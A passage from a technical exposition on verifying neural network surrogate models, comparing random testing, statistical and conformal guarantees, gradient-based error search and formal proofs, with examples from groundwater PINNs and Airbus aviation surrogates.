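The first is the PINN for the spread of contaminants in groundwater. Eiras and colleagues evaluated its squared residual at 10,000 random points and found no value above 0.0011. At a million random points, the largest value was 21.09. The corresponding residuals are about 0.033 and 4.59, so the largest residual in the longer test was 138 times that in the shorter one and close to the proved limit of 4.62.

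The second is the 50-step network of Mathiesen and colleagues, which had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data after training on 10,500 trajectories. Verification took 163 seconds and certified 99.03% of the domain, but two starting points led to errors above the tolerance of 0.1.

In this second case, the validation result was not strong evidence. A mean squared error of 0.002 corresponds to a typical error of 0.045, almost half the tolerance. If a fifth of the predicted values were wrong by 0.1 and the rest were exact, the mean squared error would still be 0.002. The researchers would have learned more by counting the validation trajectories with an error above 0.1.

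### How a failure escapes random tests

Call an input a failure if the error there exceeds the tolerance, and suppose that failures make up a share p of the domain. The probability that n independent, uniformly random inputs all miss them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

If failures fill one millionth of the domain, a million random tests have about a 37% chance of missing all of them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 4.6 million tests. If failures fill only a billionth of the domain, a million tests miss all of them 99.9% of the time.

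This explains how the two tests of the groundwater PINN could differ so much. If the large residuals fill 1/100,000 of the domain, a test with 10,000 points has about a 90% chance of missing them, while a test with a million points will average about ten points in that region.

A region that fills one millionth of the domain can still be wide if there are many inputs. With two inputs, it could be a square with sides 1/1,000 as long as the domain's. With six, it could be a cube with sides a tenth as long, and with 31, as in the TGLF surrogate, the sides could be 64% as long. A million random tests can therefore miss a failure that spans more than half the range of every input.

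### What a run of passes proves

The same formula also provides the best argument for testing. Suppose that n random tests all pass. If the probability of a failure were above p, a run of n passes would have had a probability below exp(−np). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for p gives

failure probability ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ

After a million passes, the failure probability is at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence. For 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/n.

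This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs or assume that f is smooth. The covering bound needed a Lipschitz constant for f and, with six inputs, 6.4 × 10¹³ samples, whereas here f can even have jumps. If the tests run the deployed program, the result also includes its rounding errors. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* gives a sampling guarantee for classifiers, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of inputs or classes. The theorem about exponentially many samples still holds, because it concerns the worst case, and a statistical guarantee allows rare failures.

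The user doesn't have to fix the tolerance in advance. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of inputs whose error exceeds the largest error in the test is at most ln(1/δ)/n. If the share were larger, all n samples would have had to miss those inputs, which has probability below δ. So the 10,000-point test of the groundwater PINN did show, with 95% confidence, that the squared residual exceeds 0.0011 on at most 0.03% of the domain. The result is misleading only if one takes 0.0011 for the maximum over the whole domain.

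A guarantee from testing depends on the distribution of the test inputs. If the inputs in use follow a different distribution, but none is more than C times as likely as in the test, the failure probability is at most C times the limit established by testing. An optimizer can violate this condition completely, because it may return the same bad input every time.

The test inputs also have to be new. An engineer who uses one set of tests to choose among k networks must divide δ by k, which raises the limit to ln(k/δ)/n. For 1,000 networks and 99% confidence, this is only 2.5 times the limit for one network. But if the engineer adds failed tests to the training data, as in the training loop of Abate and colleagues, the final network must be tested on new inputs.

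Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that failures are rarer than one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, or about 95 years at one second per run. Even a low failure rate allows failures if the surrogate runs often enough, whereas a worst-case bound allows none. For example, an upper limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate is compatible with four or five failures in every million uses.

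### A certificate for the average

Researchers sometimes use "certification" to mean a statistical estimate of the mean error. In *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, Esposito and Picchiami replaced a simulation of a water-pumping system with a support vector regressor, a simpler kind of learned model than a neural network, to find the average of a performance measure over all operating scenarios. Using 4,471 simulations, they estimated the surrogate's mean relative error at 0.0114, and the method guarantees this estimate to within 5% with 99.5% confidence. The whole procedure took 32 minutes, compared with about six hours and 60,610 simulations without a surrogate.

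This result doesn't limit the error in any single scenario, which is reasonable when the user needs only an average. But the argument also assumes that a mean relative error of 1% can change the average by at most 1%, which isn't always true. Suppose the measure is 1 in 99% of scenarios and 1,000 in the rest. A surrogate that is exact in the common scenarios and returns zero in the rare ones has a mean relative error of 1%, but its average is 0.99 instead of 10.99.

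### Braking distance

Airbus has used a statistical guarantee for a surrogate that must not underestimate an aircraft's braking distance. The surrogate replaces a reference model that is too computationally demanding to run on board. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes how researchers trained the network and then shifted all its predictions upward. The method comes from *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, by Ducoffe, Sébastien Gerchinovitz and Jayant Sen Gupta.

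They used 544,000 samples for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for testing. After ordinary training, the network underestimated the distance about 55% of the time. They then raised every prediction by the smallest constant that left no underestimates among the calibration samples. On the test samples, the estimated probability of an underestimate was at most 10⁻⁵, which means the network underestimated the distance for at most one of the 181,000 samples. The guaranteed limit on this probability was 4 × 10⁻⁴, with δ = 10⁻⁹.

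The simple bound for a surrogate fixed in advance doesn't apply here, because the calibration data determine the shift. The researchers instead prove a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once, so a user can look at the calibration data and then choose a smaller shift that leaves a few underestimates. For the shift that leaves no underestimates, the argument about the largest sampled error gives a tighter limit, ln(10⁹)/181,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

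The shift made the network much less accurate, because the worst calibration sample determines how far every prediction moves. The mean squared error rose from 5–6 to 94–142, depending on the training method. The lowest error after the shift came from a training objective that included an estimate of the shift.

The worst-case alternative is the monotonic network of Gauffriau and colleagues, which provably never underestimates f. Ducoffe reports that its root mean square error on an industrial dataset is 446, which is 135 times the 3.3 of an ordinary network without a guarantee. The statistical shift raised the error by a factor of four to five, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different amounts of training data.

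Ducoffe names the input distribution as the main limitation of the statistical approach. Certification authorities require a domain larger than the one in which the aircraft will operate, and the same surrogate may serve several kinds of operation. If the samples are uniform over the large domain and real landings are uniform over 1% of it, the factor C is 100, and the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ becomes 4% of real landings.

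### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction finds an error limit for a chosen failure rate α. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2024) applies it to surrogates for physics simulations and weather forecasts. The user runs the trained surrogate on n new cases with known answers and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The limit q is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The error on the next case is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

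The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest calibration error, and the next error has a 95% chance of being no larger than q. The proof works for any surrogate, and finding q takes almost no computation once the calibration cases exist.

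This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. With 99 cases and α = 0.01, q is the largest of the 99 errors. The average failure rate is then 1%, but the rate is higher for about 37% of calibration sets and above 3% for 5% of them. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) introduces the method to surrogate users and focuses on small calibration sets.

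For surrogates that output a whole field, such as the temperature at every point of a grid, Gopakumar and colleagues compute a separate limit for each cell. Their largest outputs have more than 20 million values. With α = 0.05, each cell has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, so on average up to a million of the 20 million values may exceed their limits in a single simulation. To cover all the cells at once, one can set a single limit by ranking the calibration simulations by their largest error in any cell, but this limit may be too wide for most cells. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) instead calibrates the ratio between the actual error and an estimated error that can vary from place to place, so the limit can vary too.

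The calibration cases need to resemble the cases in actual use, but they can differ from the training data. Gopakumar and colleagues tested a network for the wave equation under conditions it wasn't trained on. A common method, which switches off random units and measures how much the output varies, gave unrealistically narrow error bars. Conformal calibration with cases from the new conditions restored the intended 95% coverage.

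A statistical error bound can also replace a proved one in an argument about a system's trajectories. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) describes a method that trains a surrogate on sampled trajectories, computes the states the surrogate can reach, and widens this set so that the real system stays inside it with a chosen probability. Other work uses statistics because its networks are too large for deterministic verifiers. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), for example, uses conformal methods for networks that label every pixel of an image.

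### When the system changes over time

Calibration cases from one time may not be exchangeable with cases from a later time. Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* how quickly the guarantee can then disappear. They measure the change in distribution by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A general theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α minus a weighted sum of these distances. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the data changes when the new case swaps places with one calibration case.

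Their simplest example is a quantity that rises everywhere at a constant rate c. The starting values at p grid points are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If calibration takes place at time t₁ and use at time t₂, the distance is

2Φ(c |t₁ − t₂| √(p/2)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for a total rise of 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation, with α = 0.05 and equal weights.

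| Grid points | Total variation distance | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | none |

The drift at each point is the same in every row, but a finer grid gives more evidence of it, so the two distributions are easier to tell apart. In the limit of an infinitely fine grid, the state is a function. For the heat equation with normally distributed random starting temperatures, Stiller and colleagues prove that the distance between the distributions at any two different times is then exactly 1, however close the times are, so no guarantee based on this distance is possible.

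One recommendation is to calibrate on a coarser grid or only on the part of space that matters. For linear equations with normally distributed starting values, one can also calculate how likely each calibration case would be at the later time. Weighting the cases accordingly restores the guarantee at every future step, but on fine grids the error limits can become infinitely wide.

Such changes don't affect a worst-case bound, as long as the inputs remain in X.

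### Searching for bad inputs

Testing random inputs is a poor way to look for the largest error. A search can instead start at some input, calculate the direction in which the error grows fastest, take a small step that way, and repeat without leaving the domain. Verification researchers call this an adversarial attack.

When there are many input variables, a search that follows the slope of the error can find much larger errors than random testing. Suppose, as an idealized example, that the error is the sum of 216 variables, each between −1 and 1. The largest error is 216, at the corner where every variable equals 1, and the search goes directly to that corner. At a random point, positive and negative values mostly cancel, so the error is typically only about 8.5 in size. Fewer than one random point in 500 billion gives an error above 108, half the maximum. On a real network, a search may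 stop at a local maximum, so it is usually repeated from several starting points.

Any error found by testing is a lower limit on the worst-case error, and a proof gives an upper limit. The surrogate violates any tolerance below the lower limit and provably meets any tolerance at or above the upper limit. For a tolerance in between, the user needs a better search or a tighter proof to tell whether the surrogate meets it.

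For the two-input test functions of Novello and colleagues, the lower limit from testing and the upper limit from proof were close together, assuming that the Lipschitz constants are valid. For the groundwater PINN, testing 10,000 random points showed that the largest residual was at least 0.033, and the proof showed that it was at most 4.62. A million-point test raised the lower limit to 4.59, so the proof was nearly exact and the range had been wide because the smaller test missed the largest residuals. It is similarly unclear whether the huge limits that Giraud and colleagues proved for power grids after ordinary training are loose, because the tested and proved values alone don't show which of them is far from the true maximum.

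Knowing where errors tend to occur can greatly improve a search for them. In Howard and colleagues' string PINN, the residual is largest at the two ends, so evaluating it there would have given a lower limit close to the proved bound of 0.077.

Proving a maximum from samples generally takes more evaluations than finding it. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) studies algorithms that must return a near-maximum and prove it is close enough, using only function values and an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. When the function is known in advance, one evaluation at the right input is enough to return the maximum, but proving it may still take many, because the proof must hold for every function that fits the samples and the Lipschitz limit.

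For example, suppose the error is zero everywhere on [0, 1], but we know only that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A single evaluation finds the maximum, but we need 50 to prove that the error never exceeds 0.01, because every input must be within 0.01 of an evaluated point.

### Search and proof on the same network

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) applies a search, an incomplete verifier and a complete verifier to the same surrogates. The networks predict the stress at 81 places in an aircraft structure from 216 loads, so maintenance plans can reflect each aircraft's history. Each network has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units. They are research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was developing for use.

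They checked local stability, not error against the simulator. When every load changes by up to 5%, each predicted stress must change by at most 5%, or by at most 1 unit if the stress is no larger than 10. They checked this around each of 1,000 test points. Airbus had previously sampled random points around each test point, which was slow and covered only part of the possible changes.

The table gives results for two networks, one trained for two passes through the data and the other for 500. The search follows gradients, the incomplete verifier is CROWN, and the complete verifier uses a mixed-integer program.

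| Method | Network with 2 passes | Network with 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 442 unstable, 10.7 s | 448 unstable, 11.5 s |
| CROWN | 554 stable, 3.3 s | 529 stable, 3.4 s |
| Mixed-integer program | 558 stable, 442 unstable, 267 s | 552 stable, 448 unstable, 1,091 s |
| All three in sequence | 558 stable, 442 unstable, 16.6 s | 552 stable, 448 unstable, 320 s |

The search found every unstable point, but this became clear only when the other two methods proved the remaining points stable. After the search and CROWN, four points were undecided for the first network and 23 for the second, and the full check proved all of them stable. Using the quick methods first made the full check 16 times as fast for the first network and 3.4 times as fast for the second. For the second network, the 23 undecided points took 307 of the 320 seconds.

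These results may not carry over to better networks. About 45% of the test points were unstable, so counterexamples were easy to find. Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find, and running times to grow, as the networks become more stable. They recommend adding stability to the training objective, because longer training didn't improve it. Ducoffe (2024) reports in a follow-up presentation, *Robustness Verification*, that training with proved bounds lowered the success rate of attacks by 5 to 10% for the five most problematic outputs.

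Complete verification can take far longer than incomplete verification. For three ACAS Xu networks, Ducoffe reports that an incomplete verifier proved stability on 70 to 84% of 304,000 boxes in 7 to 15 minutes. The complete checks took between 4 hours 20 minutes and 198 hours.

### What aviation guidance asks for

European aviation guidance treats formal verification as one way to show that a network meets its requirements. According to Ducoffe and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) first guidance for machine learning in aviation, a concept paper, lists local stability among the robustness properties that developers should check after training. They say it also supports using formal methods to manage the learning process and to verify the final model. In 2023, EASA and the company Collins Aerospace also published a worked example, the ForMuLA report, which uses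 formal methods to check a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components.

Local stability is a weaker requirement than an error bound because it concerns only N. For example, a surrogate that always predicts zero stress is perfectly stable but useless. Stability helps bound the error if we also know f at the test point and how much f can vary nearby. If the error at the test point is e, and N varies by at most s and f by at most t within the surrounding box, then the error is at most e + s + t throughout the box, as in the covering bound.

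This argument still covers only the boxes around the test points. The surrogate has 216 inputs, so even if each box spanned a tenth of every load's range, 1,000 boxes would fill at most 10⁻²¹³ of the domain. Tests at points drawn from real flights can put an upper bound on how often the surrogate fails on similar flights, but a worst-case bound must hold over the whole domain.
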